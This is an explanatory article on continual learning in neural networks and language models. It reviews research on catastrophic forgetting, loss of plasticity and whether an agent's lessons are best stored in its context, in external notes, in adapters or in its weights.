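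A model can still forget while a LoRA module is in use, because the module changes the model's output on every subject. In experiments by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less than ordinary training and forgot more. Using a separate module for each task avoids this interference, but the system has to select the right one, and what it learns in one module doesn't help with other tasks.

Sparse updates change only a few of the model's weights at a time. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, of which the model looks up a small number for each token. Some slots help with grammar and other general abilities, so changing them would harm the model's performance on many tasks.

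To find the slots specific to a new fact, Lin and colleagues gave each slot a score. They multiplied its share of all the lookups for the new fact by

log[(n + 1)/(m + 1)]

where n is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and m is the number of those batches that use the slot. They used 1,000 batches. A slot that appears in all of them gets log(1), or 0, so the training algorithm leaves it alone if others score higher. For a slot that appears in nine, the factor is about 4.6. Only the 500 slots with the highest scores change.

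Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. Changing just 25 slots was enough to teach the model a single fact, that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna.

The three methods in this comparison didn't all use the same training algorithm, though sparse updates still caused less forgetting when the algorithm was the same. More importantly, Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning, and a skill such as programming may not fit into a few memory slots. Their model also had memory layers from the start of pretraining, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to models that are already pretrained and again finds little forgetting. An assistant could also look facts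 up in a separate store without changing its weights (see "Where lessons are stored").

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

The source of the training data also affects forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. Some copies imitated written answers, while others were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for success. The researchers trained dozens of copies with different settings to compare ones that had learned the new task equally well, then tested older abilities, including general knowledge, common sense and programming.

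Reinforcement learning left the older abilities almost unchanged, while imitation damaged them substantially. The same happened with a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can in simulation.

The explanation depends on KL divergence, which measures how much a new model differs from an old one. It is the average, over answers sampled from the new model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the new model than under the old. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 20% and a wrong answer 20%.

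- Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers. If it removes the wrong ones and keeps the correct ones in proportion, the model gives them 75% and 25% of the time. The divergence is log(1.25), or 0.22.
- If the model imitates a teacher who always gives the second answer, it ends up giving that answer every time. The divergence is log(5), or 1.61.

Both models are now always right, but the second has changed far more. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning leads to the policy that diverges least from the original among all those that are always right.

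The divergence between the old and new models on the new task also predicted how much the model forgot about other tasks. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment, and 71% in the language models. These figures use the divergence of the old model from the new one, which predicted forgetting slightly better than the reverse. The size of the weight change was a much poorer predictor.

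Reward isn't essential for limiting forgetting. A model that trained only on its own correct answers forgot about as little as one that also learned from its failures. In the image experiment, a network trained to imitate the correct labels closest to its existing behaviour forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning.

Interactive learning has an advantage for an agent that has to learn continually, because the agent's own attempts tend to resemble what it already does. But nobody knows exactly why a larger divergence from the original model on one task damages performance on others, and the experiments used fairly small models that each learned one new task.

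Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, trained models on several tasks in turn. With reinforcement learning, the scores of two 3-billion-parameter models on earlier tasks each fell by an average of 1.5 points. With imitation, a Qwen model's scores fell by 42 points, but those of a Llama model of about the same size fell by 4. This gap between the Qwen and Llama models shows how much forgetting depends on the original model. The results don't allow a fair comparison of the two training methods, because the models learned web and household tasks by reinforcement learning but mathematics by imitation.

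Liu and colleagues reduced the Qwen model's forgetting to 7 points by adding a familiar procedure to each new problem, such as isolating the variable, solving for it and checking the answer. The model could then connect the problem to something it had already learned.

### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but sometimes a developer has only examples of good answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation, the method described earlier, to learn from such examples without simply imitating them. Here, the copy of the model that guides the training sees an expert's answer.

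A copy of the model that can see an expert's answer is a good teacher because it usually explains the answer in the model's own way. In a test of tool use, the original model succeeded 42% of the time, and the copy succeeded every time. The copy's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained directly on experts' answers.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. The model kept each skill while learning the next when it was trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary imitation its performance on each skill fell rapidly as soon as it began the next.

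The model also learned about natural disasters that happened after its original training ended. It answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly after self-distillation and 80% after imitation. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, the scores were 98% and 80%.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary imitation and four times as long, because the model had to generate its own answers during training. Some forgetting remained. The method also depends on how well the model can learn from an example in its input. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse than imitation on science questions, but it scored four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion.

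### Tokens that are missing from the new data

In *A Deafening Silence* (October 2026), Han, Song and Park traced much of the forgetting in some language models to their output embeddings, the lists of numbers, one per token, that a model uses to calculate how probable each token is. When a model trains on Korean text, many English tokens are never the correct next token, so every training step makes them slightly less probable.

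These changes should be tiny, but Adam, a widely used training algorithm, makes them much larger. It adjusts each weight by roughly

learning rate × m/(s + ε)

where m is the average of recent gradients, the signals that indicate how to change the weight, and s is their typical size. If a tiny gradient always points in the same direction, m is about as large as s, and the weight moves almost as fast as one with a large gradient. The constant ε is usually 10⁻⁸. If s is 3 × 10⁻⁸, the weight still moves at 75% of full speed.

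Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only, which slows such a weight to about 0.03% of full speed. They tested this on eight models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on 40 million tokens of Korean. The change removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of the models, usually without reducing what they learned. The smallest model broke down at the learning rate the researchers had chosen for it, though the change helped at lower rates.

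The change also works alongside replay. In one model, it removed 70% of the forgetting by itself and 80% with 1% replayed text. But it has to be made during training, because repairing the embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5%.

The change helps much less when the new data use familiar words. With English instructions, it removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, which was mostly elsewhere in the network. An agent that spends years doing office work in English would probably benefit less than a model learning a new language.

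### Whether larger models forget less

A larger network has more ways to solve a new task, so one is more likely to be close to its current weights. It may also have more spare capacity. Marek and colleagues found that, among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

They also trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, which nearly filled its capacity. It could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with replay. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, could improve its Spanish without this loss. Replay reduced forgetting more than increasing the model's size did.

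Han and colleagues' results seem consistent with this. After the same Korean training, the loss on older material rose by 0.66 in a model with 410 million parameters, but by only 0.10 in one with 12 billion. However, the larger model had seen far fewer new tokens per parameter. In a separate, longer run, its forgetting grew from 0.04 to 0.08 between 40 million and 160 million tokens. So these results can't separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of new training.

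Yun Luo and colleagues reported the opposite in a 2023 study of language models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, in which larger models forgot more. They suggested that the larger models started with higher scores and so had more to lose. The choice of measure matters here, because a model that falls from 80% to 60% loses twice as many points as one that falls from 40% to 30%, but both lose a quarter of their original score.

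Larger models probably forget less than smaller ones that have learned the same amount, provided they have spare capacity. This gives developers of continually learning agents another reason to build large networks. But size alone is a poor predictor of forgetting, since the Qwen and Llama models in the study by Liu and colleagues were about equally large and one forgot almost ten times as much as the other. Overtraining a small network may also leave it with less capacity to learn after release.

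### Keeping all the data

The most reliable way to avoid this kind of forgetting is to keep all the old data and train on it together with the new data. The old examples then still influence every weight, so training can find a solution like (0, 2) in the two-weight network. If the network is large enough, new data don't have to displace old knowledge.

The cost grows quickly as experience accumulates. Suppose an agent collects one unit of data every month for ten years.

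| Method | Total units of training data processed |
|---|---|
| Train on each month's data once | 120 |
| Train on each month's data with an equal amount of replay | About 240 |
| Train a new network on all the data every year | 660 |
| Train a new network on all the data every month | 7,260 |

If the network grows in proportion to the data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, doubling the data quadruples the computation needed to retrain the network completely.

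Retraining once a year takes much less compute than retraining every month, but a lesson may take up to a year to reach the agent's weights. Equal replay takes even less compute, but it protects each old example less as old data accumulates. By the last month, the agent can replay less than 1% of its old data. Lin and colleagues add that modern language models go through several stages of training, so developers would have to replay material from each stage to preserve a model's knowledge and its ability to follow instructions.

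Developers may also be unable to keep all their old data. Users can ask a company to delete their records, and years of video from a robot would take a lot of storage. Some old data may no longer be worth keeping, such as last year's prices or the street plan of a city where a robot no longer makes deliveries. But the developer has to decide what to discard before knowing what the agent will need again.

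## Loss of the ability to learn

A network can keep everything it has learned and still get worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Suppose a model gets the same amount of training in a new, equally difficult language each year. If it still scores 90% on the first language but reaches only 80% on the second and 70% on the third, it is losing plasticity. It would be forgetting if its score on the first language fell from 90% to 50% as it learned the others.

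### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote. The researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of tasks. In each task, they trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. They trained it on 1,200 pictures, going through the set 250 times, then tested it on 200 new ones. Before the next task, they reset the network's output layer but kept the rest of its weights.

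They chose the pairs at random, so later tasks were no harder on average, and a falling score meant the network was learning less well. For comparison, they used a linear network, which has no hidden layers and only computes weighted sums of the pixels. A deep network that does no better than the linear one gets no benefit from its extra layers.

The deep network got up to 88% of the test pictures right in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it was only slightly better than the linear network or worse, depending on how large a step it took at each update. In an earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy falls from 89% to 77%, so the error rate roughly doubled. Other network designs and training settings made the decline start earlier or later, but most didn't prevent it.

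A second experiment ruled out forgetting as the cause. An 18-layer network learned to recognise five classes of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100, always training on all the pictures so far. At first it was more accurate than networks trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. So a developer who keeps all the old data may still have to train a new network now and then.

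### The simulated ant

Dohare and colleagues also used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, walk forwards. They changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps. The agent learned well until the first change, then did worse and worse after each one.

The agent also failed when the friction stayed the same. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Researchers usually stop such experiments at 3 million steps, so they would miss the collapse. The agent had forgotten how to walk and could no longer relearn it. Even in a constant environment, its data kept changing because its own behaviour changed.

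Part of the problem was Adam, the training algorithm described in the previous section, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate times m/s. With the usual settings, m averages over about the last 10 gradients, while s reflects about the last 1,000. If a gradient is far larger than the earlier ones, m immediately rises to a tenth of it but s to only about a thirtieth, so the weight moves by about three times the learning rate. Making both averages cover about 100 gradients reduces this to a tenth of the learning rate. This change helped the ant considerably, but its performance still declined as the friction kept changing.

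### What goes wrong inside the network

To look for causes, Dohare and colleagues used a series of 800 tasks that needed less computation. In each task, the network had to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a different way. Three things changed as the network lost plasticity.

Up to 25% of its units died, or stopped responding, over the 800 tasks. A unit, or artificial neuron, adds up its weighted inputs. In a common design, it outputs the sum if this is positive and 0 otherwise. If an update makes the sum negative for every picture, the unit always outputs 0. A small change to its weights then doesn't affect the result, so the training algorithm doesn't adjust them and the unit can stay dead.

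The weights also grew. Large weights tend to make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows learning. If the curvature of the loss is 100 times greater in one direction than in another, a step size that removes all the error in the first direction in one step removes only 1% of the error in the second. A larger step size would make the network overshoot in the first direction.

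Finally, the units' outputs became less varied. The effective rank of a layer measures roughly how many different signals its units provide. It is

exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

where pₖ is the relative strength of signal k and the strengths add up to 1. Four equally strong signals give an effective rank of 4. If one has a strength of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the rank is only about 1.2, and the layer gives later layers little to work with when the task changes.

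None of these changes fully explains the problem. Dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training, worsened the loss of plasticity without worsening the three measures. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) reports that the size of the weights can rise or fall as plasticity declines, depending on the task. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) constructs tasks on which a network with highly varied signals can't improve at all.

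The loss probably has several causes. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, identified another, in which a unit's sum is positive for every input. Such a unit isn't dead, but it only passes the sum on, so a network full of them can do little more than a linear network. They found that fixing one cause often leaves the others in place. But in several artificial tests, they nearly eliminated the loss by combining weight decay with layer normalisation, which keeps the inputs to a layer's units within a standard range. Dohare and colleagues found that a different kind of normalisation made the loss worse.

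### Continual backpropagation

A new network starts with small random weights and learns well. Ordinary training, which uses a method called backpropagation to work out how to change each weight, adds this randomness only once. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps adding a little. At every update, it does the following in each hidden layer:

1. It changes the weights in the ordinary way.
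2. It updates a usefulness score, u, for each unit. The new score is 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the w's are the weights that carry it to the next layer.
3. It counts the mature units, which are those older than a set number of updates, and adds a tiny fraction of this count to a running total.
4. When the total passes 1, it replaces the mature unit with the lowest score and subtracts 1 from the total. The replacement gets new random incoming weights, outgoing weights of zero, and a score and age of zero.

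A unit that always outputs 0.5 through outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 would score 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. One that outputs 2 through weights of 0.01 and −0.02 would score only 0.06, so the algorithm would replace it first. The new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it can't disturb the rest of the network. But those weights also give it the lowest possible score, so the algorithm protects it from replacement until it matures.

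Replacement is slow. In the experiment with 100 kinds of picture, the fraction of units replaced per update was 0.00001, so a layer of 512 units replaced one about every 200 updates.

This eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment. On the pairs of pictures, the network was still learning well after 5,000 tasks. It was only slightly more accurate than a new network, but it reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the pictures, while the new one needed about 125. When a slight penalty on large weights was also added, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps.

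Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random component. Their results don't quite support this, because a penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, was enough by itself to keep the network improving for at least 5,000 pairs of pictures. The penalty worked less well with the ant, where making it strong enough to prevent the collapse kept the weights too small for the agent to stick to good behaviour.

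Replacing units doesn't always work either. ReDo, a related method from *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), periodically resets all units whose activity is below a threshold. It improved the agents in that paper, but it did worse than the penalty alone in a preliminary test on the ant.

### Whether forgetting is "totally curable"

According to Sequoia Capital's summary of its 2026 interview with Sutton, he says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. In the 2024 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that the algorithm in its current form "does not tackle the forgetting problem".

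The picture experiments couldn't have shown a cure for catastrophic forgetting. The pairs rarely came up again, so the researchers had no reason to test whether the network remembered them. The network that learned 100 kinds of picture kept training on the old ones. The ant experiment is better evidence, since the agent with continual backpropagation kept its ability to walk. But it practised the same task throughout, and catastrophic forgetting mainly affects skills that an agent has stopped practising.

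The algorithm could even make forgetting worse. It scores units using only recent data, so if a model trains on Korean for a month, units that matter only for English may score low and be among the first it replaces. Dohare and colleagues suggest a score that accounts for which units were useful in the past. Sutton may have something like this in mind, but the published experiments don't test it.

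### Language models

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) studied models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, before starting again with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the main model.

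Training on other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. But every model eventually got worse at it, the smallest after one cycle and an 83-million-parameter model after seven. The effect was fairly small. The number of tokens before the decline begins was roughly

65,000 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. A network ten times as large therefore lasts only 6.7 times as long. The formula gives the following predictions.

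| Parameters | Tokens before the decline | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |
| 1 trillion | 540 trillion | 540 |

The last row is very uncertain because it applies the formula to a network about 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment. All three rows are far above the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for pretraining, so the problem mainly affects small overtrained models and agents that never stop learning. One agent learning from 100 tokens a second would take about 170,000 years to reach 540 trillion tokens. A million copies pooling their experience in one network would take about two months.

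Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a similar pattern in existing models. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than a version stopped at 2.3 trillion, but it scored over 2% lower on several standard tests after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. This may be closer to forgetting than to loss of plasticity, because longer pretraining had made the model's existing abilities easier to damage, so that random changes to its weights did more harm than changes of the same size did earlier in pretraining.

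Abrupt changes in the data make the loss of plasticity worse. In Liu and Mou (2026), *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, a small network had to memorise random labels for pictures of digits. When all the labels changed at once, its accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks, but when each change happened in 50 small steps, its accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Real environments often change gradually, so the usual tests may exaggerate the problem. But gradual change does not fully prevent the loss, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that three of their smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed throughout.

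Stronger weight decay in pretraining helps models learn during later fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 4 billion parameters. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, weight decay ten times the usual strength gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. For a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual strength gave the lowest pretraining loss, but three times that strength gave better results after fine-tuning. Choosing a model by its pretraining loss alone can therefore mean choosing one that learns less well later.

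Too much imitation can also make reinforcement learning less effective. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on written mathematics solutions. It scored 15.2% on a test after 2 passes through the solutions and 15.8% after 32, but reinforcement learning then improved the 32-pass version much less. That version had become so confident that it nearly always chose the same next token, so its attempts were more alike and rewards had less to distinguish. Averaging its weights with those from before the imitation, and resetting the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence, restored much of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

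Long reinforcement learning runs can stall for other reasons. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run in which a language model's programming score suddenly dropped. Training could continue after the researchers cleared Adam's running averages and updated the reference model, an earlier version that training discourages the model from straying too far from. They didn't have to reset any of the network's units, so the network itself had probably not lost its ability to learn.

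### Idle capacity and network size

Dead units reduce a network's capacity by more than their share of the units, because a weight between two layers is useful only if the units at both ends work. If 25% of the units in every layer are dead, only 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of these weights are still useful. With Adam, about 60% of the units died in the shuffled-digit tasks, which would leave 16% of the weights useful. Reducing a network to 16% of its size nearly doubles the size term in the refitted loss formula.

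The number of idle units is only a rough guide to how well a language model will learn. Idle units can be concentrated in one place. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that more than 95% of the units in one layer of a 53-million-parameter model were nearly inactive. But a 12-million-parameter model lost more of its ability to learn without a similar rise in idle units.

Larger networks usually lose plasticity later. Dohare and colleagues compared layers of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units on the shuffled digits. The smallest networks declined most, though even the largest declined somewhat. In some kinds of reinforcement learning, however, making a network larger can harm its performance. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control simulated bodies, such as a humanoid and a dog. Performance fell once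 the networks had more than about 17 million parameters. A network with 109 million parameters produced less varied signals than one with 4.5 million.

Ma and colleagues reversed this by removing a random share of the connections before training and never restoring them. On some tasks, large networks thinned this way scored up to 40% higher than complete ones and kept improving at sizes where complete networks got worse. The board-game agents described earlier benefited from size without having connections removed, so the effect depends on the task and the learning algorithm.

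An endless supply of data therefore justifies a larger network only if training keeps the extra capacity usable. The remedies look promising, but researchers have tested most of them on small networks. The largest network on which Dohare and colleagues tested continual backpropagation was of a type that usually has about 11 million parameters. Sutton's company is aiming for a trillion, roughly 90,000 times as many.

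## Where lessons are stored: in the context, in outside memory or in the weights

Catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity mainly affect agents that learn by changing their weights. An agent can avoid both by keeping its weights fixed and storing what it learns as text. Researchers disagree about whether text is enough for an agent that has to get better at a job over many years.

### One lesson in six places

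Suppose a coding agent works for a company whose test server fails on Mondays. The first time this happens, the agent spends an hour looking for a mistake in its own code. It would save that hour every week if it remembered to check the server first.

At first, the lesson is only in the context, which is the text the model can take in at once. The context includes the model's instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its commands. The agent can use the lesson for the rest of the session without any training. But the lesson disappears when the session ends, and one session is too short to reveal that the failures come on Mondays. A longer context only postpones the problem. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* cites Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels. An agent that reads and writes 100 tokens a second would fill that context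 in less than six hours.

If the agent writes a note after each session, it can later compare several weeks of notes, spot the pattern and write a rule for Mondays. A short file of notes can go into the context at the start of every session. A larger collection needs retrieval, in which a search program picks out notes that seem relevant to the task. The rule then helps only if the search finds it, and the search may miss it because a failed test on a Monday looks much like any other failed test.

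Notes can also interfere with each other. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 12 rounds of repair tasks of several recurring kinds. Its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when it retrieved only lessons from the same kind of task. In 27 further runs with the tasks in random order, an agent that used all its lessons for every task did slightly worse than one that never updated its memory.

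A developer could train the lesson into a LoRA module, the small set of added weights described earlier, instead of storing it as a note. The training examples might be Monday tasks in which the agent checks the server first. The agent would then check the server on Mondays without having to find a note. According to Transformer, a module takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, so every company could have its own.

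Changing all the weights makes room for more lessons, but the model is usually one that many companies share. If one company's server tends to fail on Mondays, the other companies' agents shouldn't learn to expect the same. The shared model would have to learn a more general lesson, such as checking that a server works before looking for a bug.

Some experimental networks have layers that change while the model runs, which is called test-time training. In Google's Titans design, a small memory module updates its own weights when the input differs from what it predicted, while the main model stays fixed. A server's first failure would cause a large update, and later failures would cause smaller ones as they became predictable. Nested Learning, also from Google, combines layers that change quickly with layers that change slowly. The fast layers might learn that the server is down today, while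 the slow layers might learn that it tends to fail on Mondays.

Google's test model for Nested Learning, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less. Ali Behrouz, who led the research, also doubted it would be enough for continual learning.

The last option is to wait for the developer's next model. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes developers training models before release in common skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. This makes sense for skills that many customers need, but the developer is unlikely to hear about one company's server, and the company may have repaired it by the time the new model comes out.

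| Where the lesson is | Room for lessons | Main cost | Who can use it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Up to a few million tokens | Processing a long text | The agent, in this session | Start a new session |
| Notes or retrieval store | Almost unlimited, but the agent can read only a little at a time | Finding and reading notes for each task | Any agent with access, even one with a different model | Delete the note |
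| Small adapter | Limited by the adapter's size | Training and storing the adapter | Everyone who uses the adapter | Remove the adapter |
| All the weights | Limited by the network's size | Training and testing the whole model | Everyone who uses the model | Restore an old version and lose later lessons |
| Layers that change in use | Limited by the size of those layers | Extra computation while the model runs | One user, unless the developer shares the changed layers | Reset the layers |
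| Next scheduled retraining | Limited by the network's size | A large training run and months of waiting | Everyone who uses the new model | Go back to the old model |

Separate weights also take more computing power to run, because a chip works efficiently when it uses the same weights for many requests at once. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to use its hardware fully. One person with a private copy of all the weights might therefore need over 100 times as much computing power per request. A large company could generate enough requests to avoid this. Adapters reduce the problem because many users can share the main network.

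### Tests of notes and long contexts

Notes can help a lot when the same problem comes back. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent 97 banking tasks, four times each, without changing its weights. The agent used Mistral Large to serve a simulated customer and could search about 700 policy documents. Two versions of the agent could also write a rule after each attempt and search for it later.

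| What the agent learned from | Average success over four attempts | Tasks solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4% | 6 of 97 |
| Whether each attempt had succeeded | 10.3% | 5 of 97 |
| The correct actions too, after a failure | 17.0% | 9 of 97 |

The three versions did about equally well on the first attempt. By the fourth, the version that saw the correct actions solved 23 tasks, and the one that was told only whether it had succeeded solved 14. The improvement came from repeating the same tasks. Lessons stored from most of the other tasks didn't noticeably help the agent when it tried the later ones for the first time. The experiment is therefore a good model of the Monday server, but it doesn't show that an agent can build general expertise from notes.

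One advantage of notes is that a different model can read them. Changes to one network's weights generally can't be transferred to a different network this way. In one test, Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with notes from the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's notes. The three researchers who ran the test all work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

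The order of tasks also matters. In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared ordinary task sequences with sequences built so that later tasks could reuse parts of earlier solutions. Memory designs differed much more clearly in the sequences built for reuse. With ordinary sequences and new tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse.

A high score at the end of a sequence may also mean that the model was good to begin with. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran every agent both with its earlier experience and from a fresh start on each problem. They defined its gain as

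(score with experience − score from a fresh start) / (highest possible score − score from a fresh start)

If the maximum score is 1, an agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The benchmark has six kinds of work. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing names and inconsistent formats, and scores higher if it needs fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

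| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which shortens its history automatically | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| The model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Full history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, a retrieval store | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
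| ACE, a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| The model's own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. This is true of most systems in the table, but Mem0 did as well as the full history with the same model. The margins of error were about 3 to 9 percentage points, so several of the differences could be due to chance.

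The benchmark also favors long contexts because each sequence has only tens of problems. An agent that worked for years couldn't fit its full history in its context. Even with the history available, agents often held on to early conclusions after feedback had shown they were wrong. Such an agent might keep avoiding the test server on Mondays long after somebody had repaired it.

*SCLATE* (2026) compared ten memory set-ups, including some with no memory, across ten models over 346 rounds. Every kind of memory was better than none. But many agents already have built-in notes, and adding a separate memory system made results worse in 11 of 50 comparisons.

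*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on professional work in 120 tasks, each with five levels. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next. In one task, it compares two versions of a chip design, then uses what it found to diagnose, repair and document faults. The best of 17 set-ups with frozen weights, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. It received feedback and a second try whenever it failed a level. Across all 17 set-ups, this raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

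These scores show that the work is hard, but they give little evidence of learning. An agent that learned nothing but had a 76% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 47% of all the levels and finish about 25% of the tasks. A second try can also help an agent that remembers nothing from the first. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends repeating the same or a similar task at several points and comparing the agent with a copy whose memory starts empty each time.

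### Eight methods and four kinds of change

None of these benchmarks tested methods that change the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study led by researchers at UC Berkeley, compared eight methods, some that change the weights and some that don't, on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model.

- GEPA and ACE change only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE edits a playbook of lessons.
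- SFT imitates correct answers. SDFT is a form of self-distillation that also keeps the model close to its previous version.
- GRPO and SDPO learn from the model's own scored attempts. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning, and SDPO trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones.
- Cartridges compress study material into a small trained component that the model loads before each question. In-place TTT changes some weights for each input, then resets them.

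The researchers tested all eight methods on three kinds of change. In the first, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology, with 500 examples of each. In the second, it learned facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and the researchers checked whether it retained facts that hadn't changed. In the third, it read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days.

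The fourth kind of change came from the agent's own actions in an email program. For example, the agent might create a label, rename it and then apply the renamed label to a message. Only ACE and SFT were tested on this kind of change.

| Method | What it gained | What it lost or failed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Learned finance quickly and scored highest on changed facts | Lost the finance gain after biology, and got worse at predicting later years |
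| ACE | Had smaller gains of the same kind, and improved at email tasks | Got worse at finance after biology, and at predicting later years |
| SFT | Improved greatly at email tasks | Stayed near chance on share prices |
| SDFT | Ended at or above its starting level in all three subjects | Struggled to learn changed facts |
| SDPO | Kept its gains in finance and biology | Damaged some unchanged facts |
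| GRPO | Learned changed facts with little damage to others | Got worse at share prices, where rewards were noisy |
| Cartridges | Stayed steady at 55% to 58% on share prices | Learned little in the new subjects |
| In-place TTT | Did little damage | Learned little |

GEPA's finance score rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly to its starting level when the method adapted the instructions to biology. So a system can forget even if its weights never change. This forgetting is easier to repair, because a developer can save the finance instructions and reuse them for finance questions.

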